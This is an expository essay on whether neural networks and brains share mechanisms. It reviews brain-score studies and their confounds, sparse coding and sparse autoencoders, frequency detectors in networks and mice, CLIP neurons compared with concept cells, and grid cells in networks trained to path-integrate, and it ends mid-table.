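*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the match between models and brains grows as models improve. The study compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models processed captions that people had written for the photographs. The researchers measured the match with a version of CKA rather than a fitted encoding model, and averaged each model's scores over the 5 percent of brain regions that matched it best.

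More capable models matched the brain better. The match correlated at 0.89 with language models' performance on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests, and at 0.53 with vision models' accuracy at classifying photographs. Shen and colleagues compare this to the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately. The models ranked similarly under other settings of CKA and under measures based on nearest neighbours, and the pattern was almost identical in all four people.

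These checks show that the correlation doesn't depend on one person or one setting, but convergence also requires independent origins. Many of the language models belong to a few families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and some are further-trained versions of others in the sample. The 36 models therefore provide fewer than 36 independent tests.

A second difficulty is that the language models received only captions, written by people who had seen the photographs. A better language model may represent more of what a caption conveys, and so more closely match the brain activity of someone looking at the scene. The match would be real, but imitation of human descriptions could explain it. Wider layers can also raise CKA by chance, although this effect should be smaller with nearly 25,000 images per person than in comparisons of about a thousand items.

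Shen and colleagues also followed models through training. In the Pythia language models, the match with the brain levelled off after about 10 percent of the training text, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their final values. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards capability. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because a change that comes first need not be necessary for what follows. The match in the middle layers also declined after that stage while performance kept rising. Researchers could test the idea directly by penalising similarity to the brain during training and checking whether the model still reaches the same performance.

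### From prediction to mechanism

The argument for transfer has two steps. The network predicts the brain's activity, so the two share a mechanism, and because they share a mechanism, findings about one hold for the other. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the first step, which they write roughly as follows:

1. If a model correlates with brain data, it does what the brain does.
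2. This model correlates with brain data.
3. Therefore, it does what the brain does.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin argue that nobody has good reason to believe the first premise. Researchers can defend the reverse, that if a model does what the brain does, it should correlate with brain data. But the conclusion doesn't follow from that and the second premise. Inferring it would be affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it must have rained, when a street cleaner may have passed.

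Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks, one clockwork and one digital. Each clock's display perfectly predicts the other's, but the fact that the clockwork one needs winding does not imply that the digital one does. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

They also notice that researchers apply the first premise selectively. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network label a panda as a gibbon, so the network is clearly not doing what people do. If the premise were true, the network's answers wouldn't correlate with people's on ordinary photographs either. They do correlate, so the premise must be false. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs adjustment.

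The argument would work with the added premise that no system without the brain's mechanism could predict the recordings this well. The claim that hard tasks allow few solutions is an attempt to supply that premise. But the premise is very strong, since a single counterexample would refute it.

A weaker version is enough if we want evidence and not proof. Let M be the claim that the network shares the mechanism. In odds form, Bayes' theorem gives

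odds of M after the result = odds of M before × P(result | M) / P(result | not M)

Suppose the odds that a network and the brain share a mechanism start at 1 to 1. If a good prediction has a 90 percent chance with a shared mechanism and a 60 percent chance without one, seeing it raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1. If controls show that other mechanisms would succeed just 5 percent of the time, the odds rise to 18 to 1. Guest and Martin doubt that a probabilistic version of the argument avoids their objection, and argue that inference to the best explanation needs a selection of good explanations to choose from. They are right that correlation alone is weak evidence here. But we can learn from a good prediction without the first premise, as long as we have some idea how easily other mechanisms could have produced it.

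A model can sometimes predict data accurately without learning the process that produced them. *From Prediction to Understanding* describes models that learned to predict orbits generated by Newton's laws. They were highly accurate but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. The article also discusses Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur's internal activity matched human fMRI better after this training. In some cases, however, it could predict choices accurately without any information about the task, by using regularities in the sequence of choices. Its activity had become more similar to the brain's even though it sometimes used a method that people don't.

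### Photographs that cannot tell two mechanisms apart

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues make a similar argument about vision in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). They argue that collections of natural images are the wrong test because many of their properties vary together. A network could predict a brain area's activity by using one property while the area responds to another.

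Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of a cat and a unit responds to the texture of cat fur. The unit predicts the neuron in ordinary photographs, where cats have both, but a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin would activate only the neuron. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed pictures of this kind to people and standard networks, people mostly went by shape and the networks mostly by texture. Yamins and colleagues had separated objects from their usual backgrounds by placing them on unrelated ones, but their realistic objects still had their usual surfaces.

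Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to rely on controlled experiments, which change one property and hold the others fixed. They reviewed such experiments in psychology and concluded that networks explain hardly any of the results.

The journal published replies alongside the paper. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so if one network fails, that counts against that network and not against the approach. James DiCarlo and colleagues wanted to keep models that work on any image and judge them by a common set of tests, which could include the psychological findings. Both replies are reasonable defences of a research programme, but neither shows that a high score on photographs identifies a mechanism. The proposal by DiCarlo and colleagues to add controlled experiments to the tests partly concedes that it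 doesn't.

### What the untrained language model had in common with the brain

In language research, we know in some detail what a brain score can measure by accident. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the three sets of recordings from 2021, focusing on the one in which people read short passages.

They first noted that the earlier work had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used for fitting. Brain activity recorded close together in time tends to be similar, whatever the person is reading. A model can therefore predict the response to a passage's second sentence fairly well from the responses to its first and third, just by identifying which passage it belongs to.

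To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained no words. Sentences had similar features if they were close together in the same passage, and unrelated features if they came from different passages. With the random division, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 81.5 percent of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 percent in the other.

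Keeping each passage entirely on one side of the division removes this shortcut. It also changed the middle layers of GPT2-XL from the worst predictors of brain activity to the best. The near-perfect score reported for these recordings in 2021 came from the random division, so it can't support a claim about shared mechanisms.

Feghhi and colleagues then used the stricter division to explain the untrained model's success. Two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage, predicted brain activity as well on their own as they did with untrained GPT2-XL added. After correction for the number of tests, adding the untrained model didn't significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

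A network with random weights still carries information about sentence length and position. One step in each layer applies a function whose outputs are slightly positive on average, and the researchers represented a sentence by adding up the activity for all its words. If each word adds 0.1 on average to some unit, a sentence of 10 words gives about 1 and a sentence of 20 words about 2. The activity also reflects position because the model adds a fixed vector to each word according to its place in the text. Even when these vectors are random, sentences at the same position receive the same ones.

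Trained GPT2-XL did better, but sentence length, position and the meanings of individual words out of context explained most of its score. Sentence structure and the senses of words in context added a little. Length and position are uninteresting. Word meaning is a real match between the network and the brain, but it doesn't require a transformer, since much simpler models also represent it.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) supports both sides of this dispute. It found that scores depended heavily on information about position, especially in models such as GPT2-XL, which process each word using only the words before it. But it also ran the same analysis on three other transformers for comparison, and concluded that the match is specific to models trained on human language. If the scores depended only on length and position, training on language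 should make little difference. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* had likewise found that training consistently raised scores in both transformers and LSTMs. The trained models therefore share something with the brain, though probably much less than the 2021 scores suggested.

### What a good prediction supports

When a layer of a network predicts new recordings well and simpler explanations fail, we learn that the layer contains the information behind the predicted part of the brain's response, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In the 2014 result, for example, category labels predicted IT less well than the network's top layer did, so the layer represented more than an object's category.

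We can infer less about single units from the prediction. With the rotated code from the two-unit example, a regression on the units would perfectly predict a neuron that follows u alone, although neither unit does.

Findings about what a brain area lacks are also poor candidates for transfer. Suppose an area responds to an object's identity and ignores its location. A layer that represents both could still predict the area perfectly, because the regression would give the units for location a weight of zero. A researcher would have to predict the units from the neurons to find out whether the layer contains anything the area lacks.

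Nor does a good prediction show that the network uses the information. Untrained GPT2-XL carries the length of a sentence without having learned to do anything with it. A researcher can test for use by removing the predictive direction from a layer's activity while the network runs:

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

The weighted sum w·x′ is then zero for every input, so the layer no longer carries that prediction. If the network's output changes, the network was using something along that direction. If the output stays the same, the network probably was not using it, unless another part of the layer holds the same information.

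## Visual features and concept cells

Encoding models compare a whole layer with a brain area, but some of the best-known matches between brains and networks are between single cells and single units. Researchers can also study how each of these detectors is built and how later stages use its output.

### Edge detectors

*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) described neurons that respond to edges and bars at a particular angle. Some of these neurons, called simple cells, behave roughly like a weighted sum. Suppose a cell weights the brightness of four neighbouring points by −1, −1, 1 and 1. Uniform light of 1, 1, 1, 1 gives a total of 0, while an edge of 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 2. If the edge moves one point to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 1, the total falls to 1. Neuroscientists often describe a simple cell's weights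 with a Gabor function, a small patch of stripes that fades towards its border.

Why would a brain have such cells? Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, looked for the answer in the statistics of natural images. They described each patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each with an activity aᵢ, and searched for patterns that would reproduce the patches while keeping most activities near zero. Their objective was to minimise

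E = Σₚ [I(p) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(p)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

where I(p) is the brightness at pixel p. The first term is the error in reproducing the patch. In the second, S is a penalty such as |aᵢ|, and λ sets its weight. The program finds the best activities for each patch with the patterns held fixed, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce E over many patches, and repeats. It also limits the size of the patterns, since otherwise it could escape the penalty by making the patterns larger and the activities smaller.

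The resulting patterns were local, oriented and selective for a certain scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells, although the objective has no term for edges. In another paper from the same year, Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that principal component analysis of natural image patches does not produce a full set of such patterns.

Pictures with two pixels show how the methods can differ. Suppose exactly one pixel is lit, so that every picture is (1, 0) or (0, 1). One possible code has a pattern for each pixel, and another has the mixed patterns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both codes reproduce every picture exactly. The one-pixel code needs a single activity of 1, while the mixed code needs two activities of size 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The penalty |a| therefore favours the one-pixel code. Principal component analysis gives the mixed patterns, because it finds the directions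 in which the pictures vary most, and one pixel is always dark when the other is lit.

Networks trained to label photographs develop similar patterns. The first layer of AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, contains striped patches at many angles, along with blobs of colour. Its designers had it apply small, local filters across the image, an idea partly borrowed from the brain. But they set the filters' initial weights at random, and the orientations emerged during training.

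The best explanation of this match is that shared image statistics led these systems to converge on similar features. Cats, sparse coding and image classifiers all process scenes where brightness changes abruptly along the borders of objects. Simon and colleagues point out that many kinds of images and sounds share statistical properties, including sparse structure at several scales, and that the same general-purpose sets of localised patterns suit both. I would therefore expect edge detectors in the early layers of almost any network trained on ordinary photographs, including networks nobody has examined yet.

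The detectors match in what they respond to, but not in how the system acquired them. The original sparse coding program adjusts each connection using information about the patterns of many other elements, which a synapse in the cortex may not have. AlexNet developed edge filters without any penalty on activity, so finding edge filters in a network doesn't show that it uses a sparse code.

The match varies even among animals. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that mouse neurons often prefer more complex patterns than the Gabor patches that describe primate cells well. A neuroscientist who had studied only mice would have made a somewhat different prediction about AlexNet.

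### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding has since become a tool for studying language models. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) considered codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Superposition would create the same situation, with more features than units. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a collection of preliminary research notes, proposed using dictionary learning, a method of this kind, to address superposition.

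A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of a model's activations, calculates feature activities f, and uses them to rebuild x as a sum of directions dᵢ:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here W, b, c and the directions are learned, and the directions have length 1. The loss has the same two parts as Olshausen and Field's objective, a reconstruction error and a penalty on activity. The main difference is that the autoencoder calculates the activities in one step instead of searching for the best ones for each input. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activities.

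Researchers borrowed a method here, and its success on photographs is not evidence that it will find the right features in a language model. It can do so only if the model's activations are sums of a few features from a larger set, and the model computes with those features. Low reconstruction error supports the claim that the activations can be written as such sums, but it doesn't show that the model computes with the features in them.

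Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), and later layers use the two separately. A red square is then (1, 1). An autoencoder with only those two directions needs activities of 1 and 1, for a total penalty of 2. If it also has room for the direction (1, 1)/√2, it can represent the red square with a single activity of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a "red square" feature, even though the model computes nothing specific to red squares.

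Patrick Leask and colleagues found something like this in 2025 when they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Either description might be useful, but we can't tell from the reconstruction which one, if any, the language model uses.

Separate training runs also produce different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that large sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model, shared only about 30 percent of their features when they started from different random weights. The 2026 work on subspaces mentioned earlier suggests that the runs may still share larger groups of directions. Because the list of features isn't fixed, a researcher who compares one feature with one neuron should at least check that the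 feature reappears in other runs.

### A detector found first in a network

Neuroscientists knew about edge-sensitive cells long before anyone trained AlexNet, but researchers found high-low frequency detectors in an artificial neural network before finding them in the brain. Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness alternates across an image, so a bird's feathers have a high spatial frequency and an out-of-focus sky has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of a small region has high-frequency detail and the other side has low-frequency detail.

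The researchers generated images that strongly activated each unit and collected photographs that did the same. They also made artificial patterns in which they could rotate the boundary and change the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together these ranges covered the full circle.

The weights showed how the units work. Their strongest inputs fall into two groups, one that responds to high-frequency texture and one that responds to low-frequency texture. Ignoring the exact sizes of the weights, a detector for high frequencies on the left computes

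d = ReLU(H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

where H and L are the responses of the two groups on each side. If the left is detailed and the right is smooth, with H_left = L_right = 1 and the others 0, the result is 2. If both sides are detailed, H_left and H_right cancel and the result is 0.

The next layer mostly uses these units to detect object boundaries, often regardless of which side has the finer detail. The researchers found similar detectors in three other architectures, each about 30 percent of the way through its network. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah writes that every vision network he has studied has them, though some of the largest split them into more specialised types.

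The 2021 article ended by suggesting that frequency detection might be common in natural vision too. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026; first preprint 2023) later provided evidence from mice. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, then trained a convolutional network overnight to predict each neuron's response. They used the network to generate the image that should excite a neuron most, then 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but should each produce at least 85 percent of the maximum response. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice.

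The varied images worked almost as well as predicted, producing on average 75 percent of the response to the single best image. As a control, the researchers altered the best image in random directions by a smaller amount. These images produced only 55 percent of the response to the varied ones, so the neurons did not simply respond to any image close to the best one.

Ding and colleagues found that many neurons had a receptive field (the part of the scene a neuron responds to) with two parts. One part needed a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece cut from a certain texture. Combining the fixed pattern with pieces of texture produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images, while filling the whole receptive field with texture produced only 31 percent. In about 77 percent of neurons, the textured part responded best to higher spatial frequencies than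 the fixed part did, and they note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors.

### How close the mouse match is

Convolutional networks tend to develop these detectors anyway, so the one used to study the mice could have introduced them. The second day of recording largely rules this out for the two-part receptive field, because living neurons responded to the images. A predictive network with a different architecture also led to similar images.

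The preference for boundaries depends more on the model. Ding and colleagues replaced the bird and the background in photographs with striped patterns, then showed the resulting images to the predictive network. Ninety-nine percent of the modelled neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary, and 39 percent responded most to a boundary where only the frequency of the stripes changed. Simulated simple cells mostly preferred a single striped pattern, so the analysis doesn't produce the boundary preference in every kind of cell. It would still be worth testing the same images in the mice.

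The mouse neurons also differ from the InceptionV1 units in that they tolerate shifts on the high-frequency side but need a particular pattern on the low-frequency side. The 2021 article describes no such asymmetry in InceptionV1, where both groups of inputs respond to texture in general. The match is limited to a sensitivity to changes in frequency and perhaps its use in finding objects.

Olah's note compares two networks that learn the same feature to two organisms that independently use the same chemical, and two networks that learn the same circuit to two organisms that acquire the same mutation. The mouse result supports only the looser kind of convergence, a shared feature. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in a wiring map of mouse cortex and found that the receiving neuron usually tolerated more variation than the sending one. This is compatible with building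 a complex detector out of simpler ones, but it doesn't show separate high-frequency and low-frequency inputs. As the map becomes more complete, neuroscientists can look for the specific arrangement found in the InceptionV1 circuit.

Shared image statistics could also explain this match, though it is less obvious which statistic is responsible. Differences between the textures of real surfaces seem a more likely common cause than blur. Frequency is a good clue to where an object ends in a photograph because photographers often focus on the object and leave the background blurred, but a mouse's visual system did not evolve on photographs, and its small eye keeps a wide range of distances about equally sharp. Someone could test the blur explanation by training a network on images that are sharp throughout and checking whether the detectors still appear.

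### Prediction in advance and matches noticed afterwards

Suppose interpretability researchers have catalogued 50 kinds of unit, and each has a 2 percent chance of resembling something in the mouse cortex by coincidence. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one will match is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

so someone who looks through the whole catalogue for a match will probably find one even if brains and networks have nothing in common. If a researcher names a single detector in advance, the probability of a coincidental match is only 0.02.

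Suppose the named detector has an 80 percent chance of appearing in mice if mechanisms are shared and a 2 percent chance if they aren't. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, finding it multiplies the odds in favour of shared mechanisms by 0.8/0.02, or 40. Some match in the catalogue has a 64 percent chance of appearing without shared mechanisms, so finding one would multiply the odds by only 1/0.64, or about 1.6, even if shared mechanisms made a match certain.

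Philosophers call the general view predictivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines it as the claim that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone fitted the theory to it. The claim is disputed, and Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that fitting a theory to known evidence has an advantage too. In the catalogue example, the date of the prediction doesn't matter in itself. A match noticed later could be equally strong evidence if the researcher had fixed in advance what would count as a match and reported every failed comparison. Naming the detector beforehand is the easiest way to ensure this.

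The evidence from mice lies between the two cases. The description of high-low frequency detectors was published before the mouse recordings, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit them. But the 2021 suggestion was tentative and did not specify an animal or a test. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022) presented an early version of the mouse finding without mentioning the detectors, and the 2026 paper draws the parallel in its discussion. So the mouse experiment was not designed to test the network finding. I think it is better evidence than an ordinary match noticed in hindsight, but the factor of 40 would greatly overstate its strength.

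### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

Edges and changes of frequency are properties of the image itself, but in 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that seem to respond to who or what is in the picture. Surgeons had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, of eight patients to locate the source of their epilepsy. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

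CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, has an image half and a text half, and learns to match photographs with their captions. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity it calculates between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −log[exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

where τ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others, and there is a matching loss for each caption. In the same year, Gabriel Goh and colleagues described units in the image half that respond to several forms of one concept. Their best-known example responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to drawings of Spider-Man.

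| | Concept cells | Multimodal neurons in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of the concept | photographs, drawings, written names | photographs, drawings, written words |
| Related concepts | some cells respond to associated people | weaker responses to associated people and things |
| Sparseness | no response to most pictures | strong responses are rare, weak ones are common |
| Origin of the association | one person's experience | captions by many people |
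| Direct causal test | silencing one cell in a patient is not feasible | easy to change one unit |
| New associations | after a few viewings | only through more training |

The selection of examples makes both kinds of detector look more specific than they are. A patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in a session. Suppose the patient knows 20,000 people and things, and a cell responds to 100 of them, or 1 in 200. If the patient sees 100 randomly chosen pictures, the cell has a 61 percent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of responding to none of them and a 30 percent chance of responding to exactly one. Of the cells like this that respond at all, 77 percent would respond to a single picture and look dedicated to it.

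Researchers can search millions of images for those that activate a unit in CLIP, but they often show only the ones that activate it most. Goh and colleagues instead labelled images across the whole range of activation for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. The strongest responses were nearly all to Trump, while weaker ones included responses to people associated with him.

In one causal test, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten label saying "iPod" was stuck on it. A person would read the label and still see an apple. However, changing the picture affects many units at once, so this test doesn't isolate the role of any single unit, as silencing that unit would.

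Single units may not be the best place to look for concepts. *From Prediction to Understanding* compares concept cells with a language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a pattern in the model's activity. It also describes experiments in which researchers gave a language model the word "good" and added a vector to its activity. One vector made the model produce "bad", and another the Spanish "bueno". The article suggests looking for similar relations in recordings from people's brains.

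### Do findings about memory carry over?

CLIP's training on captions is enough to explain most of what its units share with concept cells. A photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing of him and a picture of his printed name are likely to have similar captions, so a unit that responds to all three helps CLIP match images with text. The similarity is therefore closer to imitation of the people who wrote the captions than to independent convergence.

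The case for carrying over findings about memory is weaker still. In 2008, Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues found that neurons in the temporal lobe that had responded to a film clip became active again just before the patient reported remembering it. In 2015, Matias Ison and colleagues showed patients a familiar person in front of a landmark. After very few viewings, a neuron that had responded only to the person could start to respond also to the landmark. Patients with damage to the region can lose the ability to form new memories of events but still recognise people they knew long before, which fits this role in memory.

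Both findings depend on processes that CLIP doesn't have. A brain forms a new association by changing in response to what it has just seen, but CLIP's weights stay fixed after training. Showing it Clint Eastwood in front of the Leaning Tower of Pisa won't change its response to the next picture of the tower. Its image half also can't recall an earlier picture, because it processes each image in a single pass and keeps nothing afterwards. In Bartha's terms these are critical differences, so the human findings about learning and recall give us no reason to expect the same of CLIP's units.

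## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

CLIP and the hippocampus perform different tasks, so their differences provide little evidence about whether the same task produces the same internals. To test this, researchers need a network trained on the task that a brain area is thought to perform. Navigation is the most thoroughly studied example.

### Keeping track of position

A rat in the dark can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements. This is called path integration, or dead reckoning when sailors do it. A navigator whose ship has gone 3 km east and 4 km north from port can work out, without seeing land, that the port is 5 km away.

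In 2005, Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that seem to contribute to path integration. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room. These places form a regular triangular lattice, usually called hexagonal because every point has six nearest neighbours. Place cells in the hippocampus, by contrast, fire at one place or at a few irregularly scattered ones.

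Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in one module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to one another, and a rat has a handful of modules with different spacings. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why this arrangement suits path integration. Suppose an animal in a corridor has three modules with 3, 4 and 5 cells, numbered from 0. In each module the cells fire in turn, one per position, and then start again. At position 7, the active cells are 1, 3 and 2. After one step forward, each module moves on by one cell, to 2, 0 and 3, which is the code for position 8. The same rule works at every position, and the 12 cells distinguish 60 positions, whereas 12 place cells with one position each would distinguish only 12. Cells with irregularly scattered fields could also distinguish many positions,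 but the brain would have to learn separately which combination follows each one.

Continuous attractor networks are the leading account of how neurons carry out such a rule. In the simplest case, neurons that represent compass headings form a ring. Neighbours excite each other and inhibit the rest, so the activity settles into a single bump that can rest anywhere on the ring. Other neurons each respond to both a heading and a left or right turn, and connect back to the ring one step further round in the direction of the turn. When the animal turns right, the right-turn neurons are more active and push the bump to the right. Experimenters have found such a ring in the fruit fly.

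A grid module can work in the same way on a two-dimensional sheet whose opposite edges are joined. A bump of activity that leaves on one side re-enters on the other, so each cell fires repeatedly as the animal moves. The entorhinal cortex contains cells tuned to both a grid and a direction, and their estimated connections have the shift that the model requires. In mice, removing a receptor from this region disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration.

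### Reports that training produces grid cells

If path integration requires grid cells, a network trained only to path-integrate should develop them. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output an animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. They penalized large weights and squared activity during training, then mapped each unit's average activity across the arena and sorted the units by inspecting the maps.

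Some units responded at points on a lattice, while others responded near walls or in parallel bands. Neuroscientists have reported all three patterns in the entorhinal cortex. The wall units appeared first in training, much as border cells mature before grid cells in young rats. But the lattices followed the shape of the arena, and in a square arena they were rectangular, whereas a rat's are usually triangular. Cueva and Wei suggested raising rats in a single square room to see whether their grids would become square.

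In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a much larger navigating agent. They trained it to represent its position using artificial place cells, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) bump of activity around one location. Grid-like units appeared in a layer trained with 50 percent dropout, which silences a random half of the units at each training step. The researchers identified these units with a grid score, which measures how well a unit's activity map matches itself after rotation. A hexagonal lattice matches at 60 and 120 degrees but not at 30, 90 or 150. The score can be misleading because a map with triangular symmetry can score highly without a repeating pattern. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later argued that the units in Banino's agent were no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

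Sorscher, Mel and colleagues obtained clearer hexagons with a different target, in which each artificial place cell had a central bump surrounded by inhibition. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, they aimed to connect models with hand-tuned wiring to models trained on a task. In a later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, they reported that recurrent networks trained to path-integrate with nonnegative activity develop hexagonal grids and fit neural recordings better than hand-designed models do.

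### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how general the result was by training more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the recurrent architecture, activation function, optimiser, loss, dropout, random seed and the way the target encoded position. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. The test for grids was lenient, requiring only one unit with a high enough grid score. They also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

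Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one possible grid cell. The exact proportion would mean little because the settings were not a random sample of the ways to build a navigator, but it matters which settings worked. Grids appeared only in networks trained to output place cells with an inhibitory surround, not in those trained to output coordinates or Gaussian place cells.

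This seems to contradict Cueva and Wei, who used coordinates and found square lattices, but both results may be right because the choices Schaeffer and colleagues list don't include a penalty on activity.

Even the surround had to have a particular form. Sorscher's papers described the target as one Gaussian minus another of equal height, but their code used softmaxes, which scale each bump so that its values sum to one across the output units. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described and got no grids. They then trained 1,086 networks on other differences of Gaussians, within the range where Sorscher's theory allowed lattices. One run surpassed the grid scores from the softmax target, but two repeats with different random seeds did not.

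### How a target can contain the grid

A calculation in one dimension shows why the target matters so much. Let each artificial place cell have a narrow bump of width 1 minus a bump twice as wide, where x is the distance from its centre:

f(x) = A·exp(−x²/2) − B·exp(−x²/8)

Any such shape is a sum of waves. Leaving out a constant factor, the wave of frequency k contributes this much power to the correlations between targets:

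P(k) = [A·exp(−k²/2) − 2B·exp(−2k²)]²

In Sorscher's theory, training amplifies the wave with the most power. At wavenumber k = 0, activity is uniform, so there is no wave.

| Target | Power at k = 0 | Highest peak elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bump (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | none |
| Equal heights (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 0.14, at k = 1.18 |
| Equal areas (A = 1, B = 1/2) | 0 | 0.22, at k = 0.96 |

Only the target with equal areas favours a repeating pattern, and softmaxes make the areas roughly equal. The pattern repeats every 2π/0.96 (about 6.5) times the width of the narrow bump. In two dimensions, waves of this length can run in any direction. Nonnegative activity then favours a combination of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which produces a hexagonal lattice.

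The calculation also implies that doubling the target's width doubles the grid's spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing rose with the width they chose. Since the programmer sets the spacing by choosing the width, the spacing can't serve as a prediction about rats. Almost every network also had only one module, whereas the brain has several.

Real place cells don't closely match the artificial ones used as the training target. Recordings don't show the inhibitory surround, and real cells vary in the size and number of their fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the artificial place cells several fields of different sizes, the networks still tracked position accurately but no longer developed grid cells.

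Aran Nayebi and colleagues had nevertheless reported that networks trained on the softmax target predicted recordings from one mouse's entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks whose activity varies along more dimensions predict better simply because they give the regression more ways to fit the recordings. Their evidence, which they call preliminary, is a correlation across a small number of architectures.

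### The reply, and grids from stated constraints

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when their theory predicts them and not otherwise. If so, the theory holds, but path integration alone still isn't enough to produce grids, because the theory also depends on the training target. Their critics, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), repeated in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that trained path integrators almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them separately.

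Dorrell and Whittington don't think sensitivity to settings is fatal, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the inhibitory surround a more serious problem, because the theory needs it and there is no evidence for it in place cells.

Another approach leaves out the artificial place cells and states what a good code must do. William Dorrell and colleagues took it in *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022). Let g(x) be the activity at position x. For each movement d there must be one matrix W(d) that updates the activity correctly wherever the animal is:

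g(x + d) = W(d)·g(x) for every x

Waves meet this requirement. If one unit's activity is cos(kx) and another's is sin(kx), then

cos(k(x + d)) = cos(kd)·cos(kx) − sin(kd)·sin(kx)

and a similar identity holds for the sine. The multipliers depend on the movement but not on the position. Dorrell and colleagues proved that the requirement forces the code to consist of a small number of waves, so here the periodicity comes from path integration itself.

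They also required nonnegative activity, limited its total size, and rewarded the code for keeping positions distinct. The form of this reward turned out to matter. A linear reward keeps growing as two positions are pushed further apart, even when they are already easy to distinguish. The alternative is a penalty of exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance between the two patterns of activity and σ sets the scale. Moving the patterns from D = 0 to D = σ reduces the penalty by 0.39, but moving them from 3σ to 4σ reduces it by only 0.01, so the code improves most by separating positions that it still confuses. Dorrell and Whittington report the best codes when units are scarce:

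| | Linear reward | Reward that levels off |
|---|---|---|
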